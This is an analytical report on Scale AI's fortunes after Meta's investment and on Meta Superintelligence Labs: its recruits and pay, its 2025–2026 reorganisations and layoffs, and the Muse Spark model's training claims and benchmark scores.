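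In mid-July, Scale laid off 200 full-time employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. A spokesperson described this as "streamlining our data business" in Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* (2025). Jason Droege, who had replaced Wang as interim chief executive, told staff that Scale had expanded its generative AI work too quickly and become too bureaucratic. But he also wrote that Scale needed to "win back customers that have slowed down work with us", as quoted in The American Bazaar. Lost business was evidently part of the problem, even if Scale had been overstaffed before the deal.

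Scale survived, despite predictions that it would collapse. It told Forbes that its revenue rose nearly 15% in 2025, to just under $1 billion, and *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) describes the year as the best in the company's history. The recovery may be weaker than it looks, because a Scale spokesperson had earlier told CNBC that revenue was already close to $1 billion in 2024. Some of the growth may also have come from Meta, since Wilson Sonsini announced that the agreement would substantially expand Scale's commercial relationship with Meta.

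Cinelli said in November 2025 that the data business had grown every month since the deal, but a business that loses several large customers in June can grow every month afterwards and still be smaller than before. Cinelli also said that Scale worked with all the major AI laboratories, but its website did not list OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers at the time.

Scale has since moved towards building AI applications for large companies and governments. In July 2026, it hired Francis deSouza, former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. Scale expected applications to bring in more money than its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

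In December 2026, Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that produces data for leading AI laboratories. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, calls this the latest aftershock of the Meta deal. Eighteen months after the deal, its effect is hard to separate from other changes, especially as the laboratories now do more of their data work themselves. Faisal also names OpenAI and Google among the laboratories the team serves, so some of the customers Scale lost may have come back.

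TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* cited five unnamed people who said that the group building Meta's next models used Mercor and Surge, two of Scale's main competitors, as well as Scale. Several sources said that researchers in the group considered Scale's data low quality and preferred Mercor's and Surge's.

Using several suppliers is normal, and Meta had worked with Mercor and Surge before the deal, so that part of the report means little. The complaints about quality are more damaging because they came from several people and concern the main benefit Meta had announced. But they are anonymous opinions, unsupported by any comparison of models trained on data from the different suppliers. If they are accurate, Meta paid $14.3 billion mostly for Wang and his colleagues.

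### Meta Superintelligence Labs and its recruits

On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo that Fortune (2025) published in full. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability at most intellectual tasks. MSL included the teams that built Llama, the AI product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-established research group. It also included a new lab, which became known as TBD Lab, to develop the next generation of models. Wang led MSL as chief AI officer.

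Nat Friedman joined to lead MSL with Wang and took charge of AI products and applied research. He had run GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, before becoming an investor, and had advised Meta for a year. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, as Fortune (2025) reported that day, although Zuckerberg's memo does not mention him. Gross had been running Safe Superintelligence, a start-up he had founded with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. ETCentric, citing CNBC, reported that Meta had tried to buy the company and Sutskever had refused.

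Meta reportedly put billions of dollars into Friedman's investment firm as part of his move. Its accounts may reflect this. At the end of June, Meta held a $1.98 billion stake in entities it did not control, up from almost nothing six months earlier, and it then offered up to $3.0 billion for more. Meta did not name the entities, but the timing and size fit the reports.

Wang, Friedman and Gross were known for running companies or investing in them. The 11 other recruits named in the memo brought the technical experience.

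| Previous employer | Recruits | Work that Zuckerberg credited them with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the "o-series" reasoning models |
| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae, Pei Sun | Pretraining, post-training and reasoning for Gemini |
| Anthropic | Joel Pobar | Inference, the running of trained models |
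| Sesame | Johan Schalkwyk | The voice assistant Maya |

Seven of the 11 came from OpenAI, and six of those seven had worked on its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Meta was furthest behind in this area and had not released a reasoning model. Bansal had helped pioneer the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way. Rae had led pretraining for Gemini, which was useful experience for a company whose largest Llama model had run into trouble during training.

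Zhao was probably the most important of the researchers. Zuckerberg credited him as a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and named him chief scientist of MSL in July. That gave the division a scientific leader with the experience Wang lacked. The memo's credits are generous, though, because large teams build these models, and "co-creator" doesn't show how much one person contributed or whether they could repeat the work at another company.

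The memo left out Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office and had announced four days earlier that they were moving to Meta. Including them, at least ten researchers had left OpenAI for Meta by the end of June. Weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that none of the company's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Meta later hired Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models.

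Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. He searched research papers for the most-cited authors, drew up a list of candidates and interviewed them, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. Citations are a reasonable way to find people whose ideas other researchers use, but they are less useful for finding good engineers, especially at companies that publish little about their best models.

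In the memo, Zuckerberg still promised updates called Llama 4.1 and 4.2. The new laboratory would work in parallel to get "to the frontier in the next year or so". A little over 15 months later, Meta claimed to have reached the frontier with Muse Wonder.

### What Meta offered

The hiring drive became famous for its pay, especially the figure of $100 million. Altman said on the podcast *Uncapped* in mid-June that Meta was offering members of his team "$100 million signing bonuses" and more than that in annual pay. For comparison, Meta's research engineers could earn up to $440,000 in base salary and its software engineers up to $480,000, according to Fortune (2025). Stock and bonuses can bring an engineer's total pay to two or three times base salary, which is still below $1.5 million a year.

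Meta's statements show that its new AI hires were expensive as a group, but not what any one of them earned. The newsletter article *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, telling employees that the company was hiring for "a small number of leadership roles" and that "those people do command a premium". On its July earnings call, Meta said it expected pay to be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, partly because of a full year of salaries for the new AI staff, according to a summary by VectorShift.

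Meta's published financial accounts are not detailed enough to settle the matter. Share-based pay for all employees came to $4.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025. A $200 million stock package, spread evenly over four years, would add $12.5 million a quarter, or about a quarter of 1% of that total.

Beyer disputed Altman's figure, calling it "fake news" that the three Zurich researchers were getting $100 million each, as reported in Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025). *Meta says it's winning the talent war with OpenAI* describes a recording of a staff meeting at which Bosworth said "Sam is just being dishonest here". Bosworth objected to the suggestion that Meta was making such offers to everyone. He said that Altman was matching the offers, and that this had created a small market for a very small number of senior people.

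These denials are narrow. Beyer spoke for only three people. Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, understood Bosworth to mean that a few candidates for very senior roles might have been offered that kind of money, though not as a signing bonus. Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman wanted his staff to see Meta's recruits as mercenaries, and Bosworth was addressing thousands of employees who had not received such offers.

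Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had agreed to pay Pang $200 million over several years, the largest figure for a named researcher in these reports. This is plausible because Pang was a senior leader and Bosworth had said that leaders commanded a premium. But the claim is less well supported than Beyer's denial, since Beyer knew the terms of his own contract.

The evidence suggests that a few people received offers worth $100 million or more in total, and that most recruits got much less, though still millions. There is no good evidence that anyone received a $100 million signing bonus. Many articles repeated the figure, but most can be traced to Altman, so the repetition is not additional evidence. eWeek, for instance, stated as fact that Zuckerberg was offering signing bonuses of up to that amount.

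A signing bonus is money a new employee gets for joining, usually at once or within the first year. Technology companies pay most of a large pay package in stock that vests, meaning the employee earns it in instalments by staying. Some packages also depend on meeting targets.

Suppose a company offers a researcher $100 million in stock over four years when its shares cost $500. That is 200,000 shares, or 12,500 a quarter, worth $6.25 million a quarter if the price stays the same. If the price falls to $400, the package is worth $80 million. Part of the package may also just replace unvested stock the researcher gives up by leaving their old company.

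Altman also claimed pay of more than $100 million per year, which would total more than $400 million over the same four years. Pang's reported $200 million, if spread over four years, would be $50 million a year, less than half of Altman's figure.

Vesting also gives people a strong reason to stay. In the example, a researcher who leaves after one year keeps $25 million and gives up the other $75 million. Someone who leaves after three months gets $6.25 million at most, and nothing if the contract requires a full year before the first instalment. Even so, some of Meta's new recruits left within weeks.

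## Reorganisation, layoffs and departures, August 2025 to mid-2026

The first recruits left while Wang was reorganising Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 19 August 2025, he told staff in a memo that he was splitting the division into four groups. According to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, he wrote that Meta had to organise around research, product and infrastructure to take superintelligence seriously.

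### The four groups

| Group | Head | Task |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training Meta's largest models, from pretraining to post-training |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist | Long-term research, including ideas for TBD Lab to try at scale |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Turning models into products, such as Meta's assistant and its voice features |
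| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Chip clusters, data systems and developer tools |

*What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) quotes the memo's description of each group's task, and Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* lists the group heads. Shengjia Zhao remained chief scientist of the whole division.

TBD stood for "to be determined". The lab housed many of the summer's recruits. In October, RTÉ put its size at "a few dozen" researchers and engineers, while the rest of the division had several thousand people.

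FAIR kept its staff for the time being, but its purpose changed. LeCun had founded it in 2013 to do basic research, and it had never claimed to pursue superintelligence, as Fortune (2025) noted. In his memo, Wang made it "an innovation engine for MSL", and TBD Lab would use FAIR's ideas in larger training runs. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* describes the new hierarchy, in which LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, reported to Wang, who was 28 and had never worked as a researcher.

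Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, the team behind the latest Llama models, and moved its staff into the new groups. Executives had criticised the team after Llama 4 fell short, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima. At least three of its members announced that they were leaving around 15 August, when some of their Meta stock vested.

The team's old leaders also lost responsibilities. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had publicly defended Llama 4, did not get to lead any of the four groups. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, no longer oversaw generative AI, though Meta told the Financial Times (*Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*) that he was still "heavily involved" in its AI work. Capital Brief called the August changes the latest in a string of restructurings over six months.

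In mid-August, Meta froze hiring across the division and stopped employees from moving between its teams. By then it had recruited more than 50 researchers and engineers, including more than 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google. Managers could still request exceptions for "business critical roles", and Wang's staff considered these requests each week.

Meta called the freeze "basic organizational planning", and Wang denied that the company was cutting back on the division. By October, Meta was hiring for TBD Lab again. It had recruited Ananya Kumar from OpenAI and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, who had earlier turned down an offer worth up to $1.5 billion. But the *Financial Times* had reported in August that Meta was considering cuts to its AI staff, and the company later made them.

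### The October 2025 layoffs

On 22 October 2025, Wang announced that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs from the division. The cuts fell on FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, and spared TBD Lab, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). Just under 3,000 people remained, Research & Development World reported. The division had therefore had about 3,600 people and lost

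600 / 3,600 ≈ 17%,

or one in six.

Wang argued in his memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would have more scope and impact. Axios reported that Meta had concluded its older AI efforts were too bureaucratic. According to Research & Development World, CNBC's sources described the unit as bloated, with FAIR and the product teams competing for computing power.

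Competition for chips is a more serious complaint than bureaucracy for a company trying to train a large model, because a big training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months. When several groups share the same chips, one group's experiments can delay another's.

Meta gave the laid-off employees until 21 November to find another job inside the company, and Wang expected most of them to succeed. Those who left got 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. Meta may therefore have lost far fewer than 600 people, although FAIR would still have lost any researcher who moved to another team.

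It is unclear how many of the 600 jobs cut were at FAIR. Meta's statement names all three groups, so The Next Web's *Meta targets 20 May for 8,000 layoffs* (2026) is wrong to attribute all the cuts to FAIR. The article also wrongly places the cuts after LeCun's departure; he was still at the company in October.

### LeCun's departure

LeCun left soon afterwards. The encyclopedia entry *Meta Superintelligence Labs* puts his departure on 20 November 2025, while *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times, puts it at the end of the year. He probably announced it in November and left a few weeks later.

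The disagreement was about what kind of AI to build. LeCun has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become, because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and acting. He favours "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict how a situation will change. Such a model would predict a more abstract description of the scene, such as that a cup will fall, rather than every pixel of the next frame, and would ignore details that nobody could predict.

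TBD Lab's purpose was to scale up the kind of large models that LeCun doubted. He told the *Financial Times* that Wang's quest was "a dead end". LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion.

LeCun had obvious reasons to be bitter, but he had held these views long before he met his new boss. Meta's plan could also succeed if he is right, because a company can catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic by using their methods even if those methods eventually stop working for everyone. When LeCun left, Meta mostly lost a hedge against that possibility.

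### Recruits who left

Ethan Knight left TBD Lab for OpenAI in August 2025, less than a month after joining. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reported that Avi Verma also went to OpenAI. Rishabh Agarwal left Meta around the same time. Meta told Field that Knight was the only active TBD Lab member it had lost, because Verma and Agarwal had never started work there. The Decoder called this distinction PR hair-splitting.

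One departure within a few weeks is normal for a group of several dozen people, but three would have looked like the start of a trend. A recruit who backs out before the first day is still a failed hire, however.

Chaya Nayak, who had led product management for generative AI, also left for OpenAI that month, but she was not one of the new recruits. Zhao, the division's chief scientist, was the most worrying case for Meta. He stayed, but the *Financial Times* reported that he had threatened to leave.

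Tulloch left about a year after joining. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported his departure on 9 September 2026, citing one person briefed on the matter, who said he had put off leaving until Meta had launched its Muse assistant and new open models. His reasons were unclear, and Free Press Journal could not confirm where he was going (*Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company*, 2026).

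In late June 2026, Meta hired the safety specialists Bo Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and others from Virtue AI, a start-up that they had founded and that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had parted ways with them by 2 October, about three months later. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "the arrangement didn’t work out as planned". According to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), Meta blamed a clash of working styles and said that MSL would continue its work on safety and alignment. The team was there too briefly to have contributed much, so Meta mainly lost the expertise it had hoped to gain.

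Meta could still attract well-known researchers. In August 2026, it hired Luke Metz, who had gone from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab and back (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Researchers move between the leading companies so often that a few departures are weak evidence of whether Meta was worse at keeping people than its rivals. A retention rate for all 50-odd recruits would be much better evidence than a list of the departures that made the news.

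### The company-wide layoffs of 2026

The largest cuts came in spring 2026 and affected the whole company. Meta had already cut about 1,500 jobs in January at Reality Labs, which makes its headsets and smart glasses, and about 700 more in March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026). On 23 April, Janelle Gale, the head of human resources, told staff in a memo that Meta would lay off 10% of them, about 8,000 people, on 20 May and would leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Meta confirmed the memo to NPR, Ruwitch reported in *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

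Meta sent out the layoff notices on the planned date and moved another 7,000 employees to AI projects. It had 77,986 employees at the end of March, according to Reuters' *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026), so the layoffs and transfers together affected almost a fifth of its employees.

It is unclear how far the layoffs reached into MSL. A spokesperson declined to tell NPR which teams were growing or shrinking (*Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*, 2026). The 7,000 transfers were not a huge expansion of the division that builds Meta's models. Of the four destinations Reuters lists, two, Applied AI Engineering and Agent Transformation Accelerator, were developing agents to do work that Meta's own employees did. Both came from a programme called "AI for Work" under Bosworth, the chief technology officer.

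Applied AI had about 2,000 people, with around 50 reporting to each manager. Joining was compulsory for those selected, and staff called the transfers "the draft". Being transferred protected employees from the layoffs, according to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a *New York Times* article published in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

The team was to use data from a programme that recorded American employees' clicks, keystrokes and browsing. More than 1,600 people signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended the recording on 22 June, after private conversations and performance data became accessible to all staff.

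Meta gave AI spending as a reason for the layoffs. Gale wrote in April that they would help the company run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making". Meta planned capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce*, 2026).

Analysts at the investment bank Evercore estimated the saving from the layoffs at about $3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. That is 2.1% to 2.4% of the planned capital spending, and about ten days' profit at the rate Meta earned in the first quarter. Meta could have paid for its data centres without laying off anyone, but investors may still have wanted to see some spending restraint elsewhere.

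Reuters later found another motive. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation based on internal documents and people familiar with the project, describes a plan that Zuckerberg and his senior executives had drawn up in January. Under Project OT, short for "Organisation Transformation", AI agents would take over much of the daily work and small, "talent-dense" teams would supervise them. Zuckerberg and the executives considered cutting many teams by up to 60%, in two waves.

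Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave of layoffs on the night of 19 May, hours before the first. Employees were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents were not making people as productive as Meta had hoped. The next day he told staff that he did not expect any more company-wide layoffs in 2026 (Paul, *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs*, 2026). In June he admitted to mistakes in the overhaul (IBTimes UK, *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*, 2026).

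### Faster work or lost depth

Wang's case for smaller teams is reasonable. A team of 40 has 780 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, while a team of 400 has 79,800. Small teams also find it easier to agree on one large training run instead of ten medium-sized ones.

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg announced the division. In *Meta’s Complicated AI Context* (2026), the technology columnist Siegler was sceptical of Meta's ability to make good products but found its speed in getting back near the frontier impressive.

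But this is better evidence for creating TBD Lab than for the layoffs. The lab already had only a few dozen people before October, and Meta did not cut its staff. The May layoffs came after Muse Spark, so they cannot have helped build it.

The October cuts could have helped by freeing chips. If Meta had divided a fixed number of chips equally among everyone in the division, going from 3,600 people to 3,000 would have given each person 20% more computing power. Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on new data centres, which probably made a much larger difference. TBD Lab could have gained well over 20% if Meta closed other groups' projects and gave the lab all of those groups' chips. How Meta divided the chips is not public.

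The new recruits may also explain the speed. Meta had hired dozens of people who had already built strong models elsewhere, and they might have done just as well without the 600 job cuts in other groups. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group had told Goldman (2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*) that he expected them to need some time to settle in first.

There is less direct evidence that the cuts did harm. FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, left in May 2025, and the group then lost an unknown number of researchers in October and its founder soon after. A research group can lose a lot of knowledge that way, especially about failed experiments that were never published. Breaking up AGI Foundations also reduced continuity, but Meta wanted less of it after Llama 4 and hired people from OpenAI and Google because they worked differently.

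Morale suffered. Bosworth told employees in May that a tremendous number of them were anxious about their futures and that "It's all bad." Relying mainly on the Reuters investigation, Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, describes low morale and a culture that had turned mercenary. Most of the anger came from people who feared for their jobs or objected to the recording software, so it is not evidence that the few dozen researchers training Meta's models were unhappy or worked more slowly.

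AFP wrote in July 2026 that Meta's models had been repeatedly delayed and had disappointed even people inside the company. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, which suggests that the cuts had not seriously damaged the model-building team.

Any harm from losing research depth would take longer to show. PyTorch, the software library that much of the field uses to build and train models, grew out of the research effort that Meta began when it hired LeCun in 2013, and its benefits took years to arrive. If Meta's competitors find a successor to today's language models, Meta may regret having cut FAIR, the group most likely to have worked on one. Meta does not seem to have needed a larger FAIR to catch up with existing models.

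## Muse Spark, April 2026

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Llama 4. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which had spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods and software. The model's code name was Avocado, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*.

Four weeks earlier, the *New York Times*, citing three people familiar with the matter, had reported that Meta had postponed Avocado's release from mid-March until at least May. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* attributes the delay to internal tests, in which the model beat Google's Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3.0 and trailed the leading models in reasoning, programming and writing. Meta's leaders had also discussed temporarily licensing Gemini. Reuters' *Meta pushes AI model ‘Avocado’ rollout to May or later, NYT reports*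 (2026) cited its own source, who also placed the model between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.

Meta missed the reported March date by only about three weeks. It may have used that time to improve the model with further post-training, or it may have decided that a model behind its rivals was good enough to start a new series. The second explanation would fit the way Meta presented the release.

### What Meta released

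Muse Spark takes text, images and speech as input and produces text. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) and Axios both list text as its only output, though Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, wrote that it also produces images. The Meta AI assistant, which runs on Muse Spark, can create images, presumably by passing the request to a different model.

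The model accepts up to 262,000 tokens at once, according to the newsletter article *Life After Llama*. That is far below the 10 million that Meta advertised for Llama 4 Scout, but close to the length at which Meta trained it.

At launch, users could choose between Instant mode, for quick replies, and Thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Meta gradually introduced a third mode, Contemplating, which runs several agents in parallel. There was also a shopping mode, which draws on Meta's data about users' interests and behaviour.

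The model was free to use on Meta's website and in the Meta AI app, but only selected partners had API access. Meta did not publish the weights. On 12 May, Meta began extending the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads and its smart glasses, according to an update to the newsroom post *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026).

### The scaling ladder

Meta called the model "small and fast by design" in that post. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a longer technical post that Meta published the same day under the same main title, describes Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder". The idea is to test a training method on small models, where mistakes are cheap, and to pay for a larger model only when the results match the prediction. If each training run costs ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together cost only about 11% as much as the last. Behemoth,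 the giant Llama 4 model that Meta kept delaying, illustrates the risk of training a very large model too early.

The predictions come from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to the amount of computation used to train it. A developer trains a series of small models, measures their error and fits a curve to the results. The developer can then extend the curve to estimate the error of a much larger model.

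The same method can compare two training recipes. Suppose that under the old recipe the error is

E_old(C) = 0.9^(log10 C),

where C is the amount of computation, in units of the smallest run. The error is then 1.00 at C = 1, 0.90 at C = 10 and 0.81 at C = 100. A recipe that is ten times as efficient has the error E_new(C) = E_old(10C), so it reaches 0.90 with one unit and 0.81 with ten. In this invented example, a tenfold saving is the same thing as a 10% lower error for the same money, which sounds much less dramatic.

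Meta made this comparison and reported that its new recipe reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". This claim is about the recipe, and Meta did not say that it had trained Muse Spark with a tenth of Maverick's compute. It may well have used more than that to get a much better model.

The claim is plausible, since Meta had hired dozens of people who knew how other companies trained their models. But Maverick is a weak baseline, and Meta doesn't say whether the comparison includes the compute used to train Behemoth, the huge model from which Maverick was partly distilled. If it does, much of the saving could come from not using such a large teacher. Meta added that the recipe was much more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". This presumably refers to open models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't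 publish the base models behind their best products.

A scaling law can also fail when a developer extends it too far, because a method that works on small models may not work on large ones. Muse Spark was small by Meta's account, so it could not show whether the new recipe would work in a much larger model.

### Reinforcement learning and shorter reasoning

Meta reported smooth gains from reinforcement learning, though it called large runs "notoriously prone to instability". It measured the gains with pass@1, the share of tasks that the model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16, the share that it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

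Meta reports both pass@1 and pass@16 because reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at what it can already do while narrowing the range of approaches it tries. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. One that solves every task half the time also scores 50% on pass@1, but almost 100% on pass@16. In Meta's plots both measures rose together, so the training does not seem to have narrowed the model's range of approaches.

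The growth was log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the training steps added about the same number of points. Going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds about as much as going from 100 to 200, but takes ten times as many additional steps. So a developer can predict the gains well, but each equal gain takes more training than the last.

These two measures covered tasks the model had trained on, where it could improve by memorising. Accuracy also rose steadily on tasks it had not seen, which is better evidence. Meta did not identify those tasks, though, and they may have closely resembled the training tasks.

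Meta also trained the model to keep its reasoning short by rewarding correct answers and penalizing thinking time. On some tests, including the mathematics competition AIME, Meta found that the model first improved by thinking longer, then solved the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. Meta calls the middle phase "thought compression".

A simple scoring rule can produce the same pattern. Suppose the reward is the share of correct answers minus 0.02 for every thousand tokens. (Meta did not publish its formula, so these numbers are invented.)

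| Phase | Tokens per problem | Correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 30% | 0.28 |
| Longer reasoning | 10,000 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Compression | 4,000 | 75% | 0.67 |
| Longer again | 6,000 | 85% | 0.73 |

The reward rises throughout, even though accuracy drops slightly during compression. At first, thinking longer is worth the penalty because it solves many more problems. Once the model can solve most of them, cutting wasted steps is an easier way to raise the reward. The model can then spend tokens again where they help.

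Independent testing supports the result, though not the explanation. Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete its Intelligence Index, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6, both at their highest effort settings. But Gemini 3.1 Pro used 57 million and scored higher, so Meta had only matched Google on this measure. Short reasoning was especially valuable to Meta because it planned to offer the model free to billions of people.

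### Parallel agents in Contemplating mode

In Contemplating mode, several agents work on the same problem at once, so the model can do more reasoning without making the user wait much longer. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the agents produce solutions, refine them over several rounds and combine them into one final answer.

If one agent needs two minutes for an attempt, ten agents working side by side also need about two minutes, but they use ten times as much computation. Meta's claim that this approach gives better results "with comparable latency" therefore refers only to waiting time. Meta did not say how many agents the mode uses.

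The benefit depends on the agents making different mistakes. If three agents choose between a right and a wrong answer, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, voting adds nothing. Agents that all run on one model probably share many weaknesses, which is one reason to have them check and refine their solutions as well as vote.

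### What Meta left out

*Life After Llama* lists what Meta did not disclose about Muse Spark: the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and methods, and the maximum length of an answer. For its Llama 4 models, Meta had published the parameter counts, the number of experts and much of the design. Without these details for Muse Spark, outsiders can't check that the model is small or work out how much computation went into it. The only evidence for the training claims is therefore Meta's own statements and curves that only Meta could produce.

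Because Meta kept Muse Spark closed, testers also could not compare a downloaded copy with the version on a leaderboard, which is how they had exposed the special Maverick on LMArena. Kahn recalled the Llama 4 affair and made his verdict conditional on independent tests. Artificial Analysis supplied some on the day of release, using early access from Meta.

### Scores at launch

Muse Spark scored 52 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, which put Meta fourth. On the same scale, Maverick scored 18 and Scout 13. Artificial Analysis wrote that Muse Spark "essentially closes the gap" to the frontier in a single release.

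That is a little generous, as five points was still a visible gap. Part of the jump from 18 also came from adding reasoning, which the Llama 4 models lacked and competitors had offered for more than a year. Still, few companies have gained that much between one model and the next. (Later versions of the index are harder, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* estimates the same model at 31 on version 4.3.2.)

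The total hides large differences between subjects. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis, Kahn and *Life After Llama*.

| Test | Muse Spark | Competitors | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (problems with images) | 80.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.4% | Artificial Analysis |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts and figures) | 86.4% | GPT-5.4 82.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.2% | Meta |
| HealthBench Hard (health questions) | 42.8% | GPT-5.4 40.1% | Meta |
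| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3%, GPT-5.4 92.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 92.7% | Meta |
| Coding Index (several coding tests) | 47 | GPT-5.4 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 1427 | GPT-5.4 1676, Claude Sonnet 4.6 1648, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1320 | Artificial Analysis |

Meta's method was fairer to its competitors than it had to be. It reported every model's results at the model's highest reasoning effort. On most tests, it used the better of the competitor's published score and Meta's own measurement. For agent tests that it had to run itself, it warned that its harness might not get the best results from other companies' models.

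Muse Spark's clearest strength was health. On HealthBench, it led GPT-5.4 by only 2.7 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far behind. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data, so the model had been trained for this kind of question. OpenAI created the benchmark and an OpenAI model graded the answers, so the test was at least unlikely to favour Meta.

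Muse Spark's main weaknesses were coding and long agent tasks. If GDPval-AA ratings work like those on LMArena, the 249-point gap means GPT-5.4's work would win about four comparisons out of five. The developer Willison (2026) noted in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* that Meta's own table showed the model well behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands. But Muse Spark did well on some agent tasks. It scored 92% on a simulated telecoms help desk, and in Meta's tests it narrowly led on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research.

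Muse Spark was also weak on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. Meta used the 120 public puzzles and gave the model two attempts at each. Both choices tend to raise scores, so a strict test setup can't explain the poor result.

### Two scores on one exam

The most eye-catching score Meta reported was 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many academic subjects. Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark at 39.9%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.7% and GPT-5.4 at 41.6%. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and Wang is one of their many co-authors.

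Both scores can be right because they describe different set-ups. Artificial Analysis tested Thinking mode, in which a single model answers, while Meta's 58% comes from Contemplating mode, which uses parallel agents, with tools. Lushbinary, a software company that published a guide to the model, gives 50.2% for Contemplating mode without tools. Roughly 10 points of the 18-point difference therefore come from the parallel agents and 8 from the tools, though two testers may also get slightly different scores on the same exam.

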